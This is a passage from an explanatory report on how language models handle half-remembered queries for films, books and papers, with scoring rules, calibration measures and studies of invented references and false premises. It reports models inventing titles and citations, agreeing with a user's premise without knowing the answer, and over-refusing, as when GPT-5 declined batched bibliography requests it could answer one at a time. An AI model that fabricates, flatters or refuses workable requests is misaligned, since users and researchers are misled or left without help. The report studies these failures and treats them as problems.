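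Kalai and colleagues then asked whether someone judging models by accuracy would adopt a method that reduces wrong answers. The method has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. The other three models showed the same pattern, so judging by accuracy would favour rejecting the method for all four. When the prompt stated the scoring, the method helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the method because the model picked the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining.

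These experiments show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how much developers respond to that incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so at least one developer has accepted a lower score in exchange for fewer mistakes.

### Scoring stated confidence

The scores so far treat a title offered at 95% confidence and one offered at 40% alike. Expected calibration error takes the confidence into account. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps:

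ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. If a model gives ten titles at 90% confidence and six are right, all ten fall into one group, and the error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

The calibration error depends on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose a model offers five titles at 60% confidence, all of them right, and five at 100% confidence, three of them right. If all ten answers are in one group, the average confidence is 80% and eight of ten are right, so the error is 0. If the tester splits them by confidence level, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 in each group, so the error is 0.4.

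The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), calculated without grouping the answers. Lower scores are better. For the ten titles at 90% confidence, the six right ones contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, so the score is 3.30 / 10 = 0.33. If the confidence had been 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24.

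Six of the ten titles in this example are right, so a model that gives each one 60% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which titles to trust. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to the same ten titles.

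| Confidence given to the ten titles | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Only the Brier score improves at both steps. That makes it the best single number of the three, but the score alone can't show whether the model became better calibrated or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues give a real example from quiz questions answered by Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Adjusting the model's raw confidence with a simple formula cut the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left AUROC at 0.779, because the formula didn't change the answers' ranking by confidence. A separately trained checker that judged each answer anew raised AUROC to 0.852.

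None of these three measures counts wrong titles. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. It would also have a perfect Brier score, even though every title it gave a searcher was wrong.

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence cutoff for answering changes. Coverage is the share of queries that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The model shows a title only if its confidence is above the cutoff. For the model in the last row of the table, a cutoff of 50% shows five titles, one of them wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. A cutoff of 30% shows all ten, which raises coverage to 100% and risk to 40%. A lower curve is better because it means fewer wrong answers at the same coverage.

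A risk figure can be misleading without its coverage. Terven and colleagues tested one filter at a break-even confidence of 85%. On 2,000 quiz questions, it let through two answers, both right, so its risk was 0%. On 500 questions from another set, it let through one answer, which was wrong, so its risk was 100%.

### What counts as right

A grader can usually score the answer to an ordinary factual question using only the question and a reference answer. Kalai and colleagues set aside cases where this isn't enough, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Half-remembered queries are often like this, so a grader should record both whether the model named the title the user meant and whether the title it named fits the user's description. A wrong title is more clearly the model's mistake when it doesn't fit the description, because one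 that does fit may reflect a vague query.

Exact matching, which compares spelling, can mark a right answer wrong when a book has two titles, such as *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses to ordinary factual questions and found 40 right answers that exact matching had marked wrong, while all 64 responses it had marked right were right. They selected the responses to cover different kinds of case, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall error rate, and a single person did the review with labels suggested by ChatGPT. Matching titles can also give credit for the wrong film, since the Marx Brothers made a *Duck Soup* too, in 1933. Matching each answer to a catalogue entry, with its year and its director or author, deals with both problems.

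Graders also need a catalogue to tell a wrong but real title from an invented one. A title they can't find may still be real, because catalogues leave out many self-published books, local television programmes and obscure songs. The model may also have invented a title that the catalogue lists, since short titles such as *The Escape* are so common that a made-up one will often match something real. The grader should therefore check whether the year, author and plot that the model gives belong to the same item as the title.

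An invented title is arguably worse for the searcher than a wrong real one, because the searcher can rule out a real film by watching a clip but may keep looking for a film that doesn't exist. A scoring rule can reflect this by giving 1 point for a correct title, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong real title and −3 for an invented one. Suppose a model gives its best title a 55% chance of being the target, a 30% chance of being another real film and a 15% chance of not existing. If every mistake scored −1, the expected score for answering would be 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. With the −3 score for invented titles, it is 0.55 − 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.20, so the model should abstain.

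Lists need their own rule, because a longer list is more likely to contain the target whether or not the model knows anything. TREC's ranking scores barely penalize padding. An alternative gives 1 point if the target is on the list and takes off *L* points for each wrong title. The break-even rule then applies to each title separately, so a title belongs on the list only if its chance of being the target exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 or more, adding a second title can't raise the expected score, since two films cannot both have more than a 50% chance of being the target. Four equally likely films are worth listing only if the penalty for each wrong title is less than a third of a point. A penalty that small seems about right for a searcher who can glance down a short list.

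Hedged answers are harder to score. Kalai and colleagues sort responses into right, wrong and abstention, and leave phrases such as "I would guess" for later work. If a hedged wrong title counts as an abstention, a model can avoid every penalty by putting "perhaps" in front of each guess. If it counts the same as a flat wrong title, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. The best solution is probably to count any named title as an answer, penalize it if it is wrong, and score the hedge separately as a statement of confidence. If the model gives a percentage, a tester can use the Brier score. If it gives only words, the tester can check how often answers containing "probably" are right, then do the same for "perhaps". If the "probably" answers are right no more often than the "perhaps" answers, the model's choice between the two words doesn't show how likely it is to be right.

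### Labels for each answer

These rules lead to a labelling scheme in which a grader records six things about each response.

1. **Form:** one title, a list, a question back or an abstention. A response that names a title is never an abstention, whatever else it contains.
2. **First title:** the target, a wrong real title, an invented title, or untraced if the catalogues don't settle it.
3. **Fit:** how much of the description the first title matches.
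4. **List:** whether the target is anywhere on it, and how many titles it has.
5. **Confidence:** the percentage if the model gives one, otherwise the wording (flat, "probably", "perhaps").
6. **False details:** any untrue statement about a named item, such as a scene that it doesn't contain.

False details need their own label because a response can give the right title and still mislead. *KGHaluBench* likewise checks whether a response describes the right thing before it checks individual facts. In *HalluScore*, models with longer answers tended to have more responses that were only partly false. Claude Opus wrote about 25 words per answer and GPT-5 about 8.

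The three example answers below were constructed to show how the scheme works. All respond to the query about the costumed pair on a bicycle, for which the correct answer is *Another Fine Mess*. The title in the third example is made up.

- **Answer 1:** "It is *Duck Soup* (1927), which ends with the two of them escaping in a horse costume."
- **Answer 2:** "Probably *Another Fine Mess* (1930), about 60%. It could also be *Duck Soup* (1927), about 20%."
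- **Answer 3:** "I cannot be certain, but perhaps it is *The Mule on the Tandem* (1931)."

| Label | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One title | List | One title |
| First title | Wrong real title | Target | Invented title |
| Fit | Partial: bicycle but no costume | Good: costume and bicycle | None, as there is no such film |
| List | Not a list | Target present, two titles | Not a list |
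| Confidence | Flat | 60% and 20% | "Perhaps" |
| False details | The horse costume | None | None apart from the title and year |
| Score for first title, penalty 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 |

Answer 2 also gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for its first title. Its two percentages add up to an 80% chance that the target is on the list, and a tester can check such totals across many lists, just as with confidence in a single title.

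Answers 1 and 3 get the same penalised score, although Answer 1 is a flat statement about a real film and Answer 3 is a hedged guess at a film that doesn't exist. The separate labels record that difference. An automatic grader might also miss the error in Answer 3. *MedMemoryBench* finds refusals by searching for common phrases, and a program that searched for "I cannot" would count Answer 3 as an abstention even though it gives an invented title.

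The confidence label is probably least reliable when it is based on the model's wording. Coders in the 2021 film study agreed only moderately on searchers' hedges, and a model's hedges are probably no easier to judge. Asking the model for a percentage removes this source of disagreement but may also change how the model answers.

When a model abstains, it gives no title to mark right or wrong, so a tester who wants to know whether abstaining was a good decision has to ask again and tell the model to guess. The SimpleQA figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this check. When the model was told to guess, non-answers fell by about 62 percentage points, while right answers rose by about 6 and wrong answers by about 56. Around 9% of the abstentions therefore became right answers. Those were all over-abstentions by the strict definition, but a model that can't distinguish them from the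 rest does better to abstain on all these questions unless the break-even confidence is below 9%.

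## What models say when they cannot identify the item

The most direct evidence on made-up answers to half-remembered queries comes from Bogers, Gäde and colleagues, in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Known-Item Retrieval Capabilities of LLMs* (2025). They collected requests for books, games and films from online forums, each with an answer that the searcher had confirmed. They put the requests to four language models, several times each with the same prompt, and scored both how accurate the answers were and how far the models had made them up. ("Zero-shot" means that the prompt contained no worked examples.)

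According to the abstract, the models were "not particularly effective", and results differed a lot between models and between kinds of item. Quoting a single hallucination rate for half-remembered queries is therefore risky, because a figure for one model on films may be far off for another model on games.

In biirrr's *LLM Complex Leisure Search*, which contains the project's code and data, the files for Google's Gemini hold up to three sets of answers per request, and each answer comes with an explanation and a confidence value. The software gave Gemini up to ten attempts to produce a reply in the required format. It also has a command that looks up a game by name in IGDB, a games database. This kind of check can distinguish a real but incorrect title from an invented one.

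A form like this may encourage guessing because none of the documented fields records an abstention. A model that could not identify a book would have had to return an empty list or write its refusal in the space for the answer. Ordinary chat imposes no such form. The repeats are still useful, because a model that names a different book each time is probably guessing. If it gives the same title three times, it may have identified the book or may be repeating a mistake.

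The paper appeared at a conference in early 2025, so the four models almost certainly date from 2024 or earlier. The same six researchers published the 2026 comparison of solved and unsolved requests mentioned earlier. According to NERDS, they hand-annotated 150 requests each for books, games and films, compared the forum's answers with those of one model, and examined whether more information helped the model. That study is mainly about what makes a request solvable. Few others seem to have followed up the 2025 paper, and one Dutch research portal lists three citations for it. Researchers have measured invention much more thoroughly in two related tasks, supplying scholarly references and answering questions about things that do not exist.

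### References to papers nobody wrote

People half remember scholarly papers much as they half remember films. *SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 51 public requests for help finding a paper again. Searchers gave the topic in 93% of requests, described a method in 38%, and said when they had come across the paper in 34%. They expressed some doubt in three quarters of requests. In about 16%, they recalled a figure or other visual element, and a few described its colours or layout.

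Fris and colleagues also built a test set of 11,499 machine-written queries about 108,512 papers. One query describes a paper on bias in language data with a three-dimensional plot of intersecting purple and green regions. But the set is for testing search systems, so the results can't include an invented title, as at TREC.

A 2024 experiment by Algaba and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), comes closer because the models had to supply the references themselves. Algaba's team took citations from the text of 166 machine-learning papers, hid which works they referred to, and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the references without looking anything up. Only 64–68% of the suggested references belonged to real papers, and the rest were invented.

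The real papers the models suggested were also much better known than the ones the text had cited, with a median citation count 1,326 higher. If models treat films in the same way, one that can't identify an obscure comedy will tend to offer either a well-known comedy or one that doesn't exist. The comparison is loose, because suggesting a citation differs from answering a half-remembered query in two ways. Several papers can often support the same sentence, so a real paper other than the original may still be a reasonable suggestion, whereas a searcher has one target in mind. The sentence around a citation also comes from somebody who could consult the paper, so it should contain far fewer misremembered details than a forum post.

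*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites rates of invented references from 14% to 95% across such studies. In one set of references for medical reviews, GPT-4 invented 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%. The rates vary partly because the studies tested different models, many of them now old, and partly because they set different tasks. A model asked for a reading list can add any number of entries, unlike one asked for a particular paper.

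Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for a full bibliography entry for each. They shortened lists of three or more authors to the first author and "et al." The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for the newest papers than for the most cited ones.

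Some of the faulty entries had one bad field, such as a page number. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had swapped in another paper, even though the prompt contained the title. The test is nearly the reverse of a half-remembered query, since the model gets the title and has to supply the details. Its error rates therefore don't show how often a model would invent a title.

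Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) used a task closer to answering half-remembered queries. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, Szeider blurred known references to different degrees, such as by paraphrasing the title or leaving out the authors, and asked models to recover them. Among references to real papers, models got the title right most often and the DOI (a paper's permanent identification number) least often. A wrong DOI is a nuisance in a bibliography, but the correct title would usually be enough for someone who had forgotten what the paper was called.

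Models also differ in what they do when they can't complete a request. *PaperAsk* (2025) asked models for the bibliography entries of several named papers at once. GPT-5 refused in 66% of cases, although it could supply the same entries when asked for them one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead fabricated entries, including one whose identification number belonged to a different paper. GPT-5 abstained too often, but the researcher at least knew to look elsewhere, whereas Gemini's entries would have gone into the bibliography unless somebody checked them.

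### Questions about things that do not exist

To show that a model invented a reference, someone has to establish that the paper doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid most of this work in *PhantomBench* by starting with names they made up, so any reply that treats such a name as real is false.

Their program makes names by collecting real names of one kind, such as conferences, and counting the word sequences in them. Common sequences, such as "Methods in", serve as templates, and rarer ones, such as "Intelligent Human", supply the subject matter. Together they make *Methods in Intelligent Human*. For technical terms the program also splices words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". It then discards any name that occurs in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

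This left 62,411 names and terms. Of these, 441 imitate the titles of creative works or the names of places, such as *Rock The Great Crime* and *You Are My Heart Places*. Jung and Gonen asked models whether each thing exists, what it is, and what date and place are associated with it. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgements on a sample agreed well with those of four people. No reply can describe the thing correctly, so the share of replies that don't abstain is the hallucination rate as defined earlier.

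Six small open models had an average rate of 16% on questions about whether the thing exists, 33% on what it is, 22% on dates and 29% on places. The next table gives the rates for the 441 imitation titles and place names, the part of the test closest to films and books.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 6% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 39% | 41% | 18% | 59% |
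| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3% | 3% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 27% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 94% | 93% | 89% |

Gemma 3 went along with a false name and explained what the item was in 94% of cases, while Qwen 3 did so in 3%, although the two models are roughly similar in size. Gemma 3 also did far worse than its predecessor, Gemma 2. The cause of this behavior is evidently not common to all models of this size.

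Larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated invented names of events, works and places as real 29% to 36% of the time across all four questions. When asked what such a thing was, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did so 10% of the time, and the version with 32 billion did so 24% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, said an invented name was real only 5% of the time when asked directly, but gave an answer 80% of the time when asked where the thing was or took place.

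Those last figures are for its low reasoning setting. At the medium setting the rates were mostly lower, and Jung and Gonen conclude that more reasoning doesn't cause more invention. Their evidence is thin, because at that setting the model often ran out of space before it answered. For questions about where a term came from, it finished only about a quarter of its replies, and the rates exclude the unfinished ones. None of the 21 models tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

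The difference between the questions is more likely to last. Asking where an event took place assumes that it happened, which asking whether it happened does not. Someone who asks for the title of a half-remembered film likewise assumes that the film exists. Models might therefore be more likely to give a title than to confirm that it exists when asked separately. But the pattern has exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted false names more often when asked directly whether they existed than when asked for a date, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on all the questions when the names were of events, works and places.

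A low rate can also come from general caution. Jung and Gonen asked models the same questions about real things that appear at least 500 times in the text collection. The three models that most often abstained on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more often on these real ones. Some of their good results therefore come from abstaining too much.

A model that abstains can still make false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 included specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. In one of their examples, about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-known event of that name, then added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Similarly, a model that can't identify a film might say so and then recommend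 a "similar" film with a made-up plot.

PhantomBench's results may also apply to obscure items that do exist. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented names and on real ones that occur no more than 15 times in the collection. Across 64 combinations of model, type of name and question, the two rates had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for invented and common names. Models thus seem to treat a barely known festival much as they treat a fictitious one, which matters when a user half-remembers something obscure.

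The made-up names may be less convincing than real ones. Two people rated how specific the names in a sample were, and the invented events, works and places averaged 2.6 out of 5, while rare real ones averaged 3.6. Many people who know nothing about triathlons would still be suspicious of a "triathlon at the Shooting Championships".

The bigger difference is that PhantomBench supplies a name and tests whether the model accepts it, while a person with a half-remembered query supplies a description and needs the model to come up with the name. A model could be good at rejecting names that other people invented and still invent its own. Its own may even be harder for it to reject, because a title it composes will follow patterns that are probable under the model, whereas *You Are My Heart Places* came from a program that joined pieces more or less at random.

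### How an invented title comes to look plausible

Many of the titles that models invent unaided also fit Jung and Gonen's recipe of a familiar template and a less familiar subject. Good examples appear in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found 100 apparently invented references in 53 of these papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the references by type of error.

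Ansari classed 66 of the 100 references as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four gave a working link or number that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched no real work. One person did the sorting, and the categories overlap considerably. Ansari's main finding is that all 100 references had more than one kind of fault. This result was almost inevitable because the procedure gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category.

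The examples are more informative than the counts. One cites a paper called "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras" in the proceedings of a 2023 conference. The conference is real, and real papers follow the same title convention of an abbreviation, a colon and a technical phrase, but this paper doesn't exist. Ansari's definition of total fabrication includes an invented venue, which this example doesn't have. Another reference lists nine power engineers who did publish together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers for their paper. Anyone who knew the field would recognise the names and might well not check the other details.

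Plausible book titles are also easy to invent, because authors keep to their subjects and publishers like series. *KITAB* (2023) gives an example in which a model had to list books by Johnston McCulley, the pulp writer who created Zorro, with a person's name in the title. The first three were by McCulley and more or less met the condition. The model then kept producing variations on the title of his "Crimson Clown" stories. Each one looks credible on its own, since McCulley published several of these stories and could easily have published another.

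A half-remembered query gives the model even more details from which to invent a title. *The Mule on the Tandem* (1931), the invented title from the earlier labelling example, takes its animal and vehicle from the searcher's description and its date from the era of early sound comedies. It seems to fit better than *Another Fine Mess*, which mentions neither a costume nor a bicycle. Real titles often leave out the details a searcher remembers, because they come from a catchphrase, a character's name or a line in a song. A title that repeats the searcher's own words may therefore deserve extra suspicion. This is only a conjecture, but it could be tested on the requests and answers that Bogers and colleagues collected.

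A title that a model invented can also look more real once it has appeared in print. One of the NeurIPS references, to "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from that paper and repeated it, but an author might equally have copied it by hand. Either way, somebody who searches for the title will now find it in print.

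### Invented titles in journals and libraries

Audits of published papers show that many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large audits. In one, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026.

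The other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), estimates a much larger total, around 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. The team counted references whose titles matched nothing in the scholarly databases, then subtracted the share that had already failed to match before language models came into use. This allows for misprints and obscure sources, so long as those haven't become more common for some other reason. Because the method is indirect, it doesn't establish which particular references are invented.

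Smaller audits have found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers three series of conferences on language technology, where the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Its list of examples may include some mistakes. In one entry, two researchers cite their own joint work, so the title could belong to a paper they later renamed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on computing education, is stricter. It manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers. At the one conference with complete data for both years, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

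These figures can't show how often models invent titles, because they count papers rather than questions put to a model, and nobody knows how many of the papers' writers used a model to find references. They also leave out invented titles that a writer noticed and deleted. The increase could mean that more people use these tools, that people check less, or both, so it isn't evidence that models have become worse.

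A survey in *GhostCite* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring what users see. Of 75 researchers who answered a question about asking general-purpose models for references, 25 said they didn't use them for this. Among the other 50, 31 said they were given non-existent papers at least 20% of the time, and three said never. These are estimates from memory, and people who have been embarrassed by a fake reference may be more likely to answer such a survey. About 77% of the 75 said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, however perfect it looks.

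Members of the public have fewer ways to check, and some ask a librarian. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* quotes Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian who has had requests for nonexistent books since GPT-3.5 was released in late 2022. The borrowers didn't realise that an AI had made the books up. Such requests increased in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and not checked. Ten of the 15 books on the list did not exist, but they were attributed to real authors.

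Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* that she estimated AI chatbots generate about 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*. As worded, her estimate covers all questions that come from a chatbot, not just those that ask for something nonexistent. Gizmodo also reports that some people keep insisting that nonexistent titles are real, and a few suspect librarians of hiding the books from them. The librarian then has to prove that a book doesn't exist, which takes longer than finding one that does.

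The librarians' accounts are good evidence of harm, but they don't show how often half-remembered queries lead to it. The newspaper list came from a request for recommendations, not from an attempt to recall a book. Librarians also hear only from people who believed a title was real and came to ask for it. They don't hear from those who looked online, found nothing and gave up, or from those who got the right title from the chatbot and had no reason to ask anyone else.

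## How messy wording and misremembered details change the answer

People often type half-remembered queries quickly and get some details wrong. In TREC's film requests, Sotic and Kamps found spellings such as "alot" and "dengeros trip". Misspellings and wrong details could both push a model towards a wrong title. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which the user was vague and mistyped several words but remembered the main fact correctly.

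### A question about *Seinfeld*

In "The Beard", a 1995 episode of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*, Jerry tells the police officer he is dating that he doesn't watch the soap opera *Melrose Place*. She arranges a lie-detector test. His friend George, a habitual liar, offers only one line of advice: "It's not a lie if you believe it." Jerry cracks during the test.

In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 about a *Seinfeld* plot. The message called the soap "Melrose palace" and asked whether Jerry didn't want people to know that "hr liked that kind of a show". Jerry was the right character, but the model replied that it was George, gave him a police-officer girlfriend called Gwen, and said that Jerry coached him with a line that is actually George's.

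This query resembles a half-remembered one because it gives the model a hazy account of a plot to compare with its own memory, but the user could name the show and only wanted a detail confirmed.

In July 2026 shubhamg made about 2,250 calls to several Claude models to find out when the error occurs. Most calls offered no search tool, so the models had to answer from memory. shubhamg framed the question in three ways. Asking who takes the test, with no premise, shows whether the model can answer correctly. Adding the true premise that it was Jerry shows whether the model will contradict a user who is right. Adding the tempting but false premise that it was George shows whether the model will agree with a user who is wrong.

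The table gives the main results, which cover the first two framings. The lookup column counts wrong answers, and the other columns count replies that wrongly corrected the user. "App instructions" are the standing instructions that Anthropic's chat app puts before each conversation.

| Model | Clean lookup, no premise | Messy, true premise | Messy, true premise, app instructions | Typos tidied, true premise, app instructions |
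|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1/180 | 19/30 | 14/30 | 5/30 |
| Opus 5 | 7/90 | 2/30 | 3/30 | 3/30 |
| Fable 5 | 0/100 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5/36 | 5/36 | 0/36 | 8/36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36/36 | 0/36 | 0/36 | 4/36 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0/36 (all abstentions) | 0/36 | 0/36 | 0/36 |

Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 messy queries but made one error in 180 clean lookups. That contrast overstates the effect of messy wording, because the lookups also have no premise to contradict. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both include the premise and the app's instructions. Between those columns, fixing the typos cut wrongful corrections from 14 to 5 of 30. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40, so messy wording probably did make this model worse on this question. The drop from 19 to 14, which shubhamg credits to the app's instructions,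 could easily be chance.

Opus 5, which came out just before shubhamg published, wrongly corrected the user in only 2 of 30 messy queries, but its errors had the same details, with George in the chair and an invented girlfriend. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on the clean lookup. Six of its seven errors there came from the 25 calls at the lowest reasoning setting, and none came from the 45 calls at medium and high.

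### Correct answers that came from agreement

On the messy query without the app's instructions, Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer 31 times out of 36 and abstained the other five times. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was right 19 times and abstained 17 times. Opus 4.8 abstained in 3 of its 30 replies and was right in 8.

Sonnet gave the correct answer, Jerry, only when the user had said it first, so its 86% reflects agreement with a user who happened to be right, not knowledge. When the question contained no premise, it got all 36 answers wrong, naming George 20 times and their friend Elaine 16 times, often with invented details. It said George in 11 of 12 replies with reasoning set to high, and Elaine in 11 of 12 with reasoning off.

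Haiku abstained all 36 times when the question had no premise, and shubhamg praises it for behaving as a model without the knowledge should. That praise is a little generous, because Haiku confirmed the messy query 19 times. If it could never name Jerry unprompted, those confirmations were probably agreement with the premise too.

If a searcher adds "I think it might be *Duck Soup*" to a description, a model that replies "Yes, that's *Duck Soup*" may only be repeating the guess. To find out, a tester would need to ask again without the guess.

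### Which memories messy wording affects

A further run tested whether messy wording makes all answers worse. The model was asked about each of nine facts eight times in tidy wording and eight times in messy wording. The premise was always true, but the messy version also contained one small deliberate mistake.

Messy wording made no difference on the five well-known facts. The model never wrongly corrected the user about them in either wording, and it caught the deliberate mistake nearly every time. On the *Seinfeld* fact, wrongful corrections rose from one in eight to five in eight with messy wording, and the model caught the deliberate mistake only once in eight tries.

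From this, shubhamg concludes that phrasing is "a multiplier, not a cause", meaning that it makes a weak memory worse but doesn't affect a strong one. In this account, a memory is weak when the true fact competes with a version that people retell more often or one that suits the character better, as a lie-detector plot suits the show's liar.

An older study gives some support to the idea of a rival. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names with two meanings, such as Amazon. The models used the correct meaning 85% of the time when a question called for the one they preferred, and 75% of the time when it called for the other. One model, asked for the gender of Amazon, replied that a company doesn't have one. The preferred meaning was usually the one with the more popular Wikipedia page.

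The multiplier is less certain. With eight tries each, a rise from one to five could be chance. The *Seinfeld* fact also prompted the study because it had failed under messy wording, so it isn't a fair sample of weak memories. Wording made no difference for another weak memory. In *Arrested Development*, George Michael burns down the family's banana stand with his father's approval. When the user described this correctly, 11 of the model's 16 replies wrongly said the father had acted alone.

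Fixing the typos even made both Sonnet models worse, as the table shows. For Sonnet 4.6, shubhamg suggests that a readable premise gave the model something definite to correct, whereas the garbled one made it cautious. That may well be right, in which case messy wording can also prevent an error.

Weak memories of this kind seem uncommon. Across eight facts, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected a true premise in 6 of 40 replies and accepted a false one in 5. The counts for the older Opus 4.7 were 1 and 6. Fable 5 did neither. All 18 failures came from three sitcom questions. Another 15 questions about fiction produced one clear failure, in which the model accepted a false premise.

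### Whether the models chose to search

A model with a weak memory can still avoid an error by looking the answer up. To test whether the models would do this, shubhamg offered them a decoy search tool that returned nothing, and recorded only whether they used it or began to answer. Each model received 48 calls, half at low reasoning effort and half at high.

| Model | Chose to search | Answered from memory | Wrong from memory |
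|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 15 | 33 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 13 | 35 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3 | 45 | 18 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which didn't know the fact, nearly always searched. Opus 4.8 hardly ever searched, and 40% of its answers from memory were wrong. More reasoning barely changed that. At high effort, Opus 5 searched every time without the app's instructions but only 17% of the time with them.

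Sonnet's choices are hard to reconcile with the 36 confident errors it made without a tool. It evidently had some signal that it should check, but when it couldn't check, it named somebody anyway. A test without a search tool may therefore make such a model look less aware of its limits than it is.

### How grading by name invented and hid errors

A program was originally meant to grade the replies by taking the first character named as the answer, but it produced false results about ten times. When a reply mentioned the Lexow Committee's investigation of police corruption, the program recorded the investigator, after whom the committee is named, as the criminal. It marked five correct answers about *Django Unchained* wrong because "Django" is in the film's title. On some history questions, it reported that the models nearly always accepted a false premise, but the true rate was zero because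 they had repeated the false name only to correct it.

The program also missed errors. Sonnet 5 wrongly corrected the user 13 times, each time attributing the plot to Elaine or to another friend, Kramer. Replies such as "it's actually Elaine, not Jerry" contain Jerry's name and not George's, so the program marked 12 of the 13 as correct.

A full reading of about 900 replies found failures that involve no wrong name. In two or three of five tries, Fable 5 denied knowing of any such episode of *Frasier*, although the episode exists. One model stated the official finding on the *Empress of Ireland* shipwreck when asked directly, but disputed it in all five tries when the user stated it first. A grader of film titles would similarly need to count "There is no such film" as a false claim, rather than an abstention, if the film exists.

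*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of distortion on a larger scale. Seven models answered the same questions under 12 sets of instructions. With conventional automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the variation almost disappeared, so some reported effects of wording come from the grading method. Human graders largely agreed with the language model's judgments.

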